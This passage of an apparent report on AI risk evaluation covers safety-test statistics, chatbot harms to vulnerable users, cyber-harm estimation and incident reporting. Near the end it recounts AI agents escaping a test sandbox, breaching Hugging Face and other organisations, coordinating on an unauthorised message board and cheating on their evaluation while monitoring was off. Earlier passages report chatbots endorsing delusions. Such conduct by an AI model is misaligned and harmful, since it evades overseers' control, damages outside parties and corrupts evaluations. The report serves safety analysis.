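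Many tests are much smaller. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) uses several published sets of prompts, including one from the Center for Countering Digital Hate with ten prompts on suicide and self-harm. The approximation is rough for so few prompts, but by the exact formula, a chatbot could pass all ten and still fail about 26% of the time. The study also includes a suicide scenario and a self-harm scenario, which researchers ran in batches of 100. A batch without failures would give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate.

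If MLCommons divided AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts evenly among the 12 hazards, each hazard would have 1,000. Even if a model gave no unsafe responses to the suicide and self-harm prompts, the upper bound on its rate of unsafe responses for that hazard would be 0.3%, three times the threshold for "Excellent".

The calculation also makes some generous assumptions. It treats the conversations as independent, but the 983 versions in *SAFE-Teen* came from only 106 scenarios, so they provide less information than 983 unrelated ones would. It assumes that the grader notices every failure. If the grader missed half, the bound for 1,000 conversations would double to 0.6%. The bound also applies only to conversations like those in the test. Evaluators can partly compensate by choosing difficult scenarios, because a low failure rate on those suggests a low rate on easier ones, but they may not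 know which scenarios are difficult for a chatbot until it fails.

### Failures that build up over time

A long conversation gives a chatbot more opportunities to fail. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance of giving a bad reply to each dangerous message, which is good enough for an "Excellent" grade on AILuminate. Over 200 such messages, the chance of at least one bad reply is 1 − 0.999<sup>200</sup>, or about 18%, even if the chatbot doesn't get worse as the conversation goes on.

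A chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's odd belief may well get worse over a long conversation. The chatbot rereads the conversation before writing each reply, so if it has agreed with the belief 50 times, it reads 50 examples of itself agreeing. The user may also become more convinced and bring up stronger versions of the belief. Single-prompt tests miss this because every prompt starts a new conversation.

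One solution is to test models on long, real conversations. For *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) collected chat transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots. They removed identifying details and selected 589 extracts, most about 20 messages long. After each user message, they had a newer model write the next reply, and an AI grader checked it for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion. They then returned to the original transcript for the next message.

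Failures to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the extracts included 350 earlier messages. Delusion-related behaviour also became more common in longer conversations with GPT-5.4. This is strong evidence that tests with short conversations can underestimate the danger, although the transcripts came from very few people.

GPT-5.4 did much better than older models overall. It showed delusion-related behaviour in 15.6% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o when given the same messages. The rate in the original transcripts, where GPT-4o wrote most of the replies, was 86.2%, but that is a less fair baseline because the researchers had selected extracts in which the chatbot behaved badly.

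Another drawback of replaying a transcript is that the user can't react to the new model. A better reply early on might have calmed the person, but their next message in the transcript would still show the same distress. Simulated users can react, though perhaps not as a real person would. Moore and colleagues also caution that their test leaves out the memory systems some chatbots use to recall earlier conversations, and that a good score is not evidence that a model is clinically safe.

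Weilnhammer and colleagues graded every turn of their simulated conversations to detect failures that develop gradually. Concerning behaviour increased as the conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. In some conversations it rose and then declined, so grading only the last reply would have missed the earlier problem.

Evaluators still have to decide how long a simulation should be. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tried 10 to 30 turns and chose 20, because most conversations had settled into a pattern by about the 15th. Conversations with real users may take longer to settle, since the *DelusionEval* results changed after hundreds of messages. *SimAI* (2026) describes a different approach, in which a psychological model determines how a vulnerable user's behaviour changes over a prolonged conversation. Researchers still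 need to find out whether its results match those from expert role play or real conversations.

OpenAI reported better results in October 2025, when it estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a set of long, difficult conversations where users asked for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Such requests are easier to recognise than a gradual increase in dependence or delusion.

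None of these tests follows a user for weeks. An evaluator could approximate this by running a simulated user through 30 daily sessions with the chatbot's memory switched on, then grading all the conversations together. The simulated user's decline would still be a guess about human psychology, so clinicians would need to compare it with what they see in patients.

### Signs of distress in real conversations

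Developers can also look for signs of distress in their users' conversations. OpenAI and outside clinicians wrote detailed descriptions of these signs, and the company's systems searched ChatGPT conversations for them. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the percentage of users active in a given week who showed these signs. The last column multiplies these percentages by 900 million weekly users, the figure used in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026).

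| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People, at 900 million weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05%, including implicit signs and suicidal thoughts | 1.35 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

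One person can appear in more than one row, so the rows can't be added up. Multiplying a weekly figure by 52 to get a yearly total would also be wrong, because many of the same people may show signs of distress week after week.

OpenAI warns that the estimates could change a lot as its methods improve, because even a very accurate system produces many false alarms when it searches for something rare. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide, and that the system detects 800 of them but also wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else, or about 700 people. It would report that 0.15% of users were at risk instead of 0.10%, and almost half of those flagged would be false alarms. The estimates could also be too low, since some people never tell a chatbot what they are planning.

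Even an accurate estimate would measure how many users are in distress, not how many the model harmed. People have suicidal thoughts and psychotic episodes for many reasons, and some turn to a chatbot because they are already unwell. The 1.35 million people could include both people whom ChatGPT persuaded to call a crisis line and people whose condition it made worse. The total could also rise because more people started using ChatGPT to talk about their problems.

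To estimate harm, an evaluator would also need to know how often the model responded badly and what happened to the user afterwards. OpenAI estimated that a GPT-5 update had reduced undesirable replies in real conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. It did not give the starting rate, so the rate could have fallen from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. In a test of more than 1,000 deliberately difficult conversations, 91% of the new model's replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77%. Because the test used hard cases, the remaining 9% isn't an estimate of the failure rate in everyday use.

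In August 2026, NPR was still using the October 2025 estimate of suicidal planning. OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2025, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026). As the title indicates, safeguards outside the conversation can also fail. Evaluators who grade only a chatbot's replies can't tell whether a warning would reach a parent.

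### Randomised studies of chatbot use

Researchers can also use randomised trials, like the one in the biology laboratory, to study how a chatbot affects its users' wellbeing. Such trials are the best way to separate the chatbot's effects from problems users already had.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and blocked their access to more than 30 AI assistants, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group, but the effect was small, about 0.1 standard deviations. It also reported meeting more people in person. The difference in loneliness remained among the 442 people who answered a follow-up survey two weeks after the experiment.

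The researchers found no significant effect on participants' emotional state or broader psychological wellbeing. The loneliness result is still notable because most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without AI they had asked friends or colleagues for help. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, so their expectations may have influenced those ratings.

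Purpose-built products can have different effects. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a randomised trial of an AI wellbeing app for students. After six weeks, students with the app felt more positive emotions than those without it, and their loneliness had fallen faster over the semester. The app was built to support wellbeing, so the trial provides little evidence about a general-purpose chatbot that someone starts using as a therapist.

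Studies without randomisation can follow people for longer, but their results are harder to interpret. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the companion service Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Continued use of chatbots for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. But people whose lives were getting worse may also have turned to chatbots for company. Almost two-thirds of the original group didn't answer the second survey, so the results may not represent the whole group, even though the researchers adjusted for the dropouts.

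Randomised studies have been far too small to measure rare, severe harms. By the 3/*n* rule, if nobody in a group of 300 had a psychiatric emergency during a two-week study, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Among a million similar users, that would be 10,000 emergencies. The average effect could also be small even if the effect on a few vulnerable people was large.

Developers could run much larger experiments. For example, OpenAI has added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It could give a feature like this to a random half of its users a month before everyone else, and compare how often the two groups later showed signs of distress. With millions of users, even a small difference would be measurable. An experiment like this would need independent ethical review, and it would be wrong to withhold a feature that developers already had good reason to think prevents suicides.

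## Estimating how likely and how large a harm is

If a model completes a simulated attack in six of ten attempts on a cyber range, evaluators still don't know how much damage it will do. The damage also depends on how many people use the model for attacks, how well real companies defend themselves and how much each successful attack costs the victim. Evaluators have little direct evidence about some of these factors, so they combine test results with crime statistics and expert judgement.

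### The expected-harm formula

Expected harm is the average harm per year that would result if the same year could happen many times over. For one pathway, such as phishing or an attack on a power grid, evaluators multiply three numbers:

expected harm = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They do this once for a world with the AI model and once for a world without it. The difference is the harm that the model adds. In this invented example, the model leads more people to try an attack and makes each attempt more likely to succeed:

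| | Attempts per year | Probability of success | Harm per success | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the model | 1,000 | 2% | $5 million | $100 million |
| With the model | 1,500 | 3% | $5 million | $225 million |

The model adds $125 million in harm a year. The 500 extra attempts would add $50 million at the old success rate, and the higher success rate would add $50 million if the number of attempts stayed the same. The other $25 million comes from the higher success rate on the extra attempts. A model could also increase the harm from each successful attack, for example by helping criminals find a company's most valuable data. Evaluators repeat the calculation for each pathway and add up the results.

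The same formula can be used for harm to chatbot users by counting people in crisis instead of attempts, and injuries instead of dollars. Subtracting the harm that would have happened without the chatbot is especially important here, because the chatbot could reduce harm overall if it persuaded enough people to get help.

Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show how the harm is distributed. A certain loss of $100 million and a 1% chance of losing $10 billion have the same expected harm, but only the second could be a catastrophe under California's law. Evaluators should therefore report the chance of very large losses separately.

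### Stages of an attack and access to the model

Most attacks have several stages, and the attacker has to complete all of them. The probability of success is then the product of the stage probabilities:

*P* = *p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>

Each *p* is the chance of completing that stage after completing the earlier ones. Anterola and colleagues give an example for an attack on a company network, with probabilities from an earlier study of ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay:

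| Stage | Probability |
|---|---|
| Get into the network | 60% |
| Run malicious software | 50% |
| Gain higher privileges | 70% |
| Move to other machines | 65% |
| Collect data | 90% |
| Send the data out | 85% |
| Do damage or obtain money | 80% |
| **Whole attack** | **8.4%** |

Each stage of the attack succeeds at least half the time, but the whole attack succeeds only about once in 12 attempts. If a model raised the chance of moving to other machines from 65% to 80%, the whole attack's chance of success would rise from 8.4% to 10.3%.

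Evaluators can easily misuse this formula by measuring each stage separately and ignoring differences between attackers. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and complete each of two stages 90% of the time, while the other half complete each stage 10% of the time. The average completion rate is 50% for each stage, and multiplying the two averages gives 25% for both. The real figure is 41%, because most attackers who complete the first stage are skilled and will probably complete the second.

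Some stages of an attack can succeed in more than one way. An attacker might get into a network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw, and needs only one of these to work. If the chances are 30% and 20%, and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.8), or 44%. An evaluator who considered only one route would underestimate the attacker's chance of getting in.

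The added harm also depends on who can use the model. Anterola and colleagues multiply it by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that any customer can use online. For restricted access, they multiply four fractions and add a fifth number for leaks:

exposure = access × remaining ability × permitted use × undetected misuse + leaks

Suppose a developer's checks let in 20% of would-be attackers, filters leave 80% of the model's ability, usage limits allow half as many requests, and monitoring misses half of the misuse. Multiplying these fractions gives 0.04. If theft of the model adds another 0.01, the exposure factor is 0.05, and the $125 million in the invented example falls to about $6 million. For a model that anyone can download, the factor can exceed 1, because users can copy it and remove its safeguards.

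### An estimate for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues used this method to estimate how much harm a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add each year. They divided cybercrime into ten pathways, from phishing to attacks on critical infrastructure. Only two of their main inputs come from outside data:

| Input | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly harm from cybercrime without AI | $500 billion, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion | Crime surveys and security spending |
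| Success rate with AI on two pathways that target large companies | 60% | Mythos Preview's results on the cyber range The Last Ones |
| Attempts, success rates and harm on each pathway without AI | For phishing, 80 million attempts, 10% success and $10,000 per success | Assumed, so that the ten pathways add up to $500 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% more, depending on the pathway | Assumed |
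| Success rates with AI on the other eight pathways | 0.1% to 30% | Assumed |
| Exposure under each kind of access | From almost 0 to 2 | Assumed |

Even the outside data are rough. Lukosiute and colleagues (2026) estimated the $500 billion figure by scaling up results from surveys of British businesses and American individuals and by using global security spending. The figure leaves out some costs, such as stolen trade secrets. The 60% success rate comes from only ten attempts, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 26% to 88%.

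With these inputs, the model would add $67.9 billion in harm a year if any customer could use it online. The total changes enormously with access:

| Who can use the model | Added harm per year | If cybercrime without AI costs $100 billion to $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion | $27.2 billion to $271.6 billion |
| Any customer, online | $67.9 billion | $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion |
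| Any customer, with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9 billion to $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06 billion to $0.63 billion |
| The developer's staff only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with a benchmark of $1 billion a year, which they take from California's threshold for a single incident. Safeguards would have to remove about 98.5% of the exposure from public access to bring the added harm below that benchmark. The reassuring result for vetted customers depends on exposure factors that nobody has measured. They make a strong claim only about unrestricted online access, where the added harm exceeds the benchmark across the whole range of cybercrime costs.

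The total depends more on the assumption that AI would make common crimes somewhat more common than on the abilities the cyber range tests. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from lower-skill crime such as phishing and email scams, where the extra attempts and success rates are assumed. By the same method, a model that never completed the range would still add $49.9 billion, and one that completed it every time would add $79.9 billion.

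The calculation also leaves out a potentially large harm because it applies the higher success rates only to the extra attempts, as if existing criminals never used the model. In the invented example, this would count 500 attempts at 3%, or $75 million, instead of the full $125 million. If existing attackers also reached the higher success rates on the six pathways where AI improves them, the total would be about $164 billion. The real effect would probably be smaller because not every criminal would adopt the model, but even partial adoption could add tens of billions of dollars.

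Defenders' use of AI would reduce the total, but Anterola and colleagues assume no such benefit in their main estimate. They believe defensive AI is most mature against phishing and similar crimes. If it cancelled out 75% of the added harm from lower-skill attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

Multiplying the seven stage probabilities gives an 8.4% success rate for an attack on a large company, while the cyber range gives 60%. Neither figure fits the pathway well, because the range used a preset way in and the stage probabilities came from ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. Anterola and colleagues used the 60% and did not resolve the difference. With 8.4%, the two pathways would add about $2.5 billion instead of $18 billion.

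Because the dollar figures are so uncertain, Anterola and colleagues propose a trigger that doesn't depend on them: every company would add safeguards once a model can complete The Last Ones from start to finish. To avoid relying on one lucky attempt, they would require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success always meets that condition. Requiring a lower bound of 5%, for example, would protect better against luck.

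### Why there is no number for biological attacks

Anterola and colleagues couldn't produce a similar estimate for biological attacks. Police and insurers have records of many thousands of cyberattacks, so researchers can correct a bad estimate of how often attackers succeed. Experts can estimate the number of biological attacks attempted, the chance of success and the number of casualties, but sophisticated biological attacks have almost never happened, so there are too few to check those estimates against.

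Existing tests also concentrate on the stages where information is the main obstacle. Models score close to the maximum on some planning tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for human experts. The later stages require materials, equipment and practical skill, and evaluators have no agreed way to measure how much AI helps with those stages.

Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a 50% chance of making a workable plan and a 0.1% chance of completing the later stages, so its overall chance of success is 0.05%. A model that made planning certain to succeed could only double the overall chance, to 0.1%. A model that raised the chance of completing the later stages to 1% would increase the overall chance tenfold, to 0.5%. An evaluator who tested only planning could therefore overestimate the first model's danger and miss the second's.

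Practical obstacles may not protect people for long. Anterola and colleagues point to AI tools that design biological molecules and to laboratory robots that could take over manual work. Some stages can also be completed in several ways, so an attacker who fails with one method could try another.

Trials that cover most of the process are more informative, but they are rare and hard to compare. In Anthropic's trials with experts, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high on written protocols as those without it. The figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 1.97, just below the company's warning level of 2. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the company published no confidence intervals, so these differences could be due to chance.

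According to Anterola and colleagues, a usable threshold would need a panel of experts to estimate how much AI helps at each of the hardest stages of an attack, and evaluators to combine those estimates. The threshold might be a doubling of the chance of a successful attack. Until someone does this work, evaluators can report the test results and which stages they cover, but the lack of an overall estimate doesn't mean that the risk is low.

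### Ranges and bands instead of single figures

Much of Anterola and colleagues' approach comes from a method for AI risk modelling that Murray and colleagues published in 2025. It has six steps:

1. Define scenarios by attacker, target and method.
2. Model how each scenario leads to harm.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose test results that can indicate how much AI changes the risk.
5. Estimate the change.
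6. Combine the estimates into an overall risk.

For step 4, a test must be hard enough for current models and relevant to the scenario, and other researchers must have confirmed its results. For step 5, evaluators ask experts to estimate what a test score means for a real attack. They can supplement the experts with AI models that simulate them, which is much cheaper, but the simulated experts may agree only because they learned from the same texts.

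Murray and colleagues' method differs from Anterola and colleagues' mainly by keeping the uncertainty in every number. In the invented example, experts might expect 1,200 to 2,000 attempts with AI and a success rate of 2% to 5%. The estimated harm would then rise from the original $100 million by $20 million using both low values, or by $400 million using both high values. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer picks a value from each range, calculates the harm and repeats this thousands of times. An evaluator could then report, for example, that 90% of the results fell below a certain amount. Anterola and colleagues left this step for later, so their $67.9 billion estimate looks more precise than it is.

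Probabilistic risk assessment became prominent during the Apollo space programme and later spread to nuclear power and other industries. Engineers use it to work out which sequences of failures could cause an accident and how likely each sequence is. For these estimates, they often know how frequently parts such as pumps and valves fail. A neural network has no comparable set of parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour can change after further training.

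In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) ask assessors to estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten. Assessors trace each risk from a feature of the system, such as a capability or its access to the internet, to the people or institutions it could harm. They also work backwards from possible harms to their causes. At each step they record their evidence and assumptions, so a critic can see which judgement to challenge.

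The method covers harms from a model's skill or its mistakes, and has a category for small harms that accumulate over mass use. An assessor could use that category for a chatbot that encourages many users' delusions, a harm that a risk model based on separate criminal attacks would not cover.

Broad bands avoid false precision, but they can give a decision-maker very little guidance. If the yearly chance of an event is between 1% and 10%, and the damage would be between $100 million and $1 billion, the expected harm is between $1 million and $100 million a year. A company might release a model at the low figure but not at the high one.

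Wisakanto and colleagues accept this loss of detail to cover as many risks as possible, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. This is a sensible way to decide which risks need closer study. But for cyberattacks, where evaluators have crime data and good tests, the method of Murray and colleagues should give more useful estimates.

### What 272 experts believe

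Some risks have neither a record of past harm nor a test that captures them, so researchers ask experts. The Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues covered 24 risks and included 272 experts from 37 countries. It ran in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 sets of ratings. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, for example putting 40 points on "substantial" and 10 on "catastrophic". In the second and third rounds, the experts could revise their answers after seeing charts of the whole group's responses.

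They did this for two futures. In "business as usual", companies and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In the other, they make practical, cost-effective efforts. These are the average probabilities of a catastrophe, the top level of the survey's scale (more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example):

| Risk | Business as usual | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
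| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The surveyed experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual. With practical efforts, they put five above 10%: the first three in the table, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. They still gave every risk at least a 5% chance. The survey left "practical efforts" vague, so experts may have imagined very different policies.

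Saeri and colleagues warn that the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". A weather forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on 100 days can check whether it rained on about 20 of them. Nobody can check a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe this way, because the five years will happen only once. The confidence intervals show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. For dangerous capabilities, the interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4%, and the true risk could lie well outside it.

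The estimates may be too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, and people worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. In earlier research on long-range forecasts, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with a record of accuracy did. Saeri and colleagues say their results are within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. This is a weak check, because an expert estimate of 20% could pass it even if the true figure were 2%.

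Readers also can't combine the 18 probabilities into the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the categories overlap and the survey had no question about the combined probability. A biological attack with a model's help could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and several catastrophes could have the same cause. Treating the categories as independent, with a probability of exactly 10% each, would give a chance of about 85%, but it would ignore these connections.

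At the cyber estimate of $67.9 billion a year, a publicly available model like Mythos Preview would add about $340 billion in losses over five years, more than three times the survey's threshold for a catastrophe. If the experts had accepted that estimate and counted the combined losses from ordinary cybercrime, they should have put the probability for weapons and cyberattacks far above 21%. They may have expected less harm or been thinking only of a few huge attacks, but an average probability doesn't show which.

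The rankings are probably more useful than the percentages, but they also depend on how the question is asked. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, which includes some of the harm chatbots do to their users, ranked 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most. Some experts may have cared about harms that the severity scale doesn't capture well. An evaluator who used only the severity ranking might give these harms too little attention.

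### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

Calculations that subtract the harm expected without AI estimate marginal risk, the risk that a model adds beyond what already exists without it. The result depends on the baseline used for comparison. In the invented example, the new model added $125 million compared with a world that had no such AI. But if a competitor's model is already available and criminals use it to make 1,400 attempts a year with a 3% success rate, expected harm is already $210 million, so the new model adds only $15 million.

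Both figures are correct. The $125 million is how much worse off people are because criminals have AI, and the $15 million is how much would change if one company released one more model. A government deciding whether AI needs regulation should look at the larger figure, while the smaller one is relevant to the company's decision about whether to release its model.

Developers use different baselines. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* measures a model's help with biological and chemical threats against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but reports that some companies now compare their models with competitors' models. These companies' policies allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor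 releases a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards.

The argument for these clauses is that strict safeguards do little good if criminals can use another company's model. A careful company could lose customers without making anyone safer. The argument is most convincing when the other model is free to download, because its developer can't take it back.

But a competitor's online model may not stay available. Its developer could later fix the safeguards or ban the criminals, who would then move to the new model. The new model might also be cheaper or reach more people. And if every company uses the latest competitor as its baseline, large increases in risk can look small. Eight releases that each add $15 million would together add $120 million, almost as much as the original $125 million, yet each company could truthfully say its own model made little difference. Comparing every model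 with a fixed year, such as 2021, avoids this problem.

The EU AI Office discussed the clauses with the Code's signatories on July 17, 2026. According to CADE, it said companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin (2026) reports that the Office published its account of the meeting on August 3 and set strict requirements for evidence and procedure that companies must meet to use the clauses.

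The Office's position is narrower than the term "marginal-risk clauses" suggests. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes these clauses as provisions for changing a company's approach to safety because competitors are releasing more capable and possibly unsafe models. Evaluators can still compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, as in the laboratory trial. A company that uses a competitor's model as its baseline should also publish its estimate for a world without AI, so readers can see how much risk the comparison leaves out.

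## Finding and reporting serious incidents

Once people are using a model, evaluators can check their estimates against real events, but only those that somebody notices. If a user dies after weeks of conversations with a chatbot, the developer may see from its logs only that the person stopped writing. A relative, a coroner or a journalist may have to connect the death to the chatbot and tell the company.

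### How a developer finds out

Developers who follow the Code keep collecting information about a model after its release (post-market monitoring). Samwald and colleagues list 11 ways to do this. For example, developers can collect users' feedback, offer incident forms and anonymous reporting channels, pay outsiders who find flaws (bug bounties), analyse usage logs in ways that protect privacy, and look for signs of misuse in known malware and on public forums. They must take the listed examples into account but don't have to use them all. To find serious incidents, they must also review sources such as police and media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases. Developers should tell users and companies that build on the model where they can report an incident.

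No single method of finding incidents works for every harm. A developer can see in its usage logs that one account is sending hundreds of requests about hacking hospitals, but not whether the attacks succeeded. The logs are even less informative about suicide, because the developer has no practical way to learn what happened to each user who showed signs of planning it. If another company runs the chatbot and pays to use the model, the developer may not have the conversations at all.

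Outside researchers can find problems that a developer has missed. Under the Code, developers normally give independent evaluators free access to a model after its release. Developers must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, such as not misusing users' data, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days.

Several breaches by AI agents became known in 2026, in different ways. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion into its systems before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Anthropic, apparently prompted by that case, searched more than 140,000 past test runs and found three breaches of other organisations, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that outside security researchers revealed in September that OpenAI's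 agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks, and that it could not confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

A company that finds an incident may not report it promptly. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. The company waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public nearly two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for a comment.

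Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes the AI Office's own reporting channels. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously. A company that builds on a model can complain that the model's developer has failed to report incidents. The general public also has a complaints tool, but it doesn't cover the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a bereaved family couldn't use it to complain that a developer had failed to report a death.

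### What developers must report, and when

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", in the words that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. National authorities receive reports too where appropriate. The Code gives specific deadlines for the initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
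|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | 15 days |

The reporting period starts on the day the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed is enough, so a developer can't wait for proof of causation. The deadlines are probably shortest for infrastructure incidents and cyberattacks because a quick warning may still limit the damage.

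The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that it was involved, the developer's response and any recommendations for the authorities. The developer can add an analysis of the causes later, including the inputs and outputs that led to the harm and any safeguards that failed. The developer also adds related patterns from its monitoring, such as the number of near misses, and notes any missing information in the report. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

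Suppose a developer receives chat logs on March 1 from the sister of a user who has died, and the logs make it reasonable to suspect that the chatbot contributed to the death. The initial report is due by March 11. While the case is open, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first update is due by April 8. If the developer resolves the incident on May 1, the final report is due by June 30. The developer must keep its records for at least five years.

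Under this arrangement, the authorities get basic facts before the developer has finished investigating. OpenAI later apologised for not following this approach with the Australian breach, and said it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting for its internal investigation to end.

A weakness of the deadlines is that they start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so a developer that monitors its models poorly has longer to report and may never have to. The Code also doesn't specify whose awareness counts, and a junior employee might read the sister's email weeks before anyone on the safety team does. Developers may also combine similar incidents in one report if they occur within the reporting period, so there can be fewer reports than incidents.

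American state laws have similar or shorter deadlines but much narrower triggers:

| Law | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | From January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 72 hours | From the start of 2027 |

According to Fischer and Presta, all three laws define a critical safety incident in essentially the same way. This definition will normally exclude a suicide that a chatbot contributed to, whereas the Code requires the developer to report such a death within ten days. New York's 72-hour deadline is therefore stricter than the Code's deadlines only for the few events that New York's law covers.

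No federal law clearly requires companies to report breaches by escaped agents. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require reports of events such as ten or more deaths, $100 million in damage or a loss of control. But according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the bill would exclude events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", which is when the best-known breaches happened.

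### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, several OpenAI models were taking a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced their safeguards to see how much they could do. The models got out of the isolated test environment and compromised parts of both OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates:

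| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security investigation after an outage, but the leaders responsible don't know the significance of the message board |
| July 10 to 13 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
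| July 19 | A security alert at OpenAI leads to an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI announces its models' involvement |

The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents already had the right answer but wrongly believed that the scoring system would reject it. The agents obtained some private data and login credentials from Hugging Face and copied private test data into a public dataset. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the others.

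OpenAI normally uses automated systems to monitor its models' written reasoning, but these weren't running during the test. The company estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The monitoring it had in July might have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved its detection of this kind of behaviour using what it learned from the incident. OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

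Three outside investigators examined the agents' behaviour, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that they worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning.

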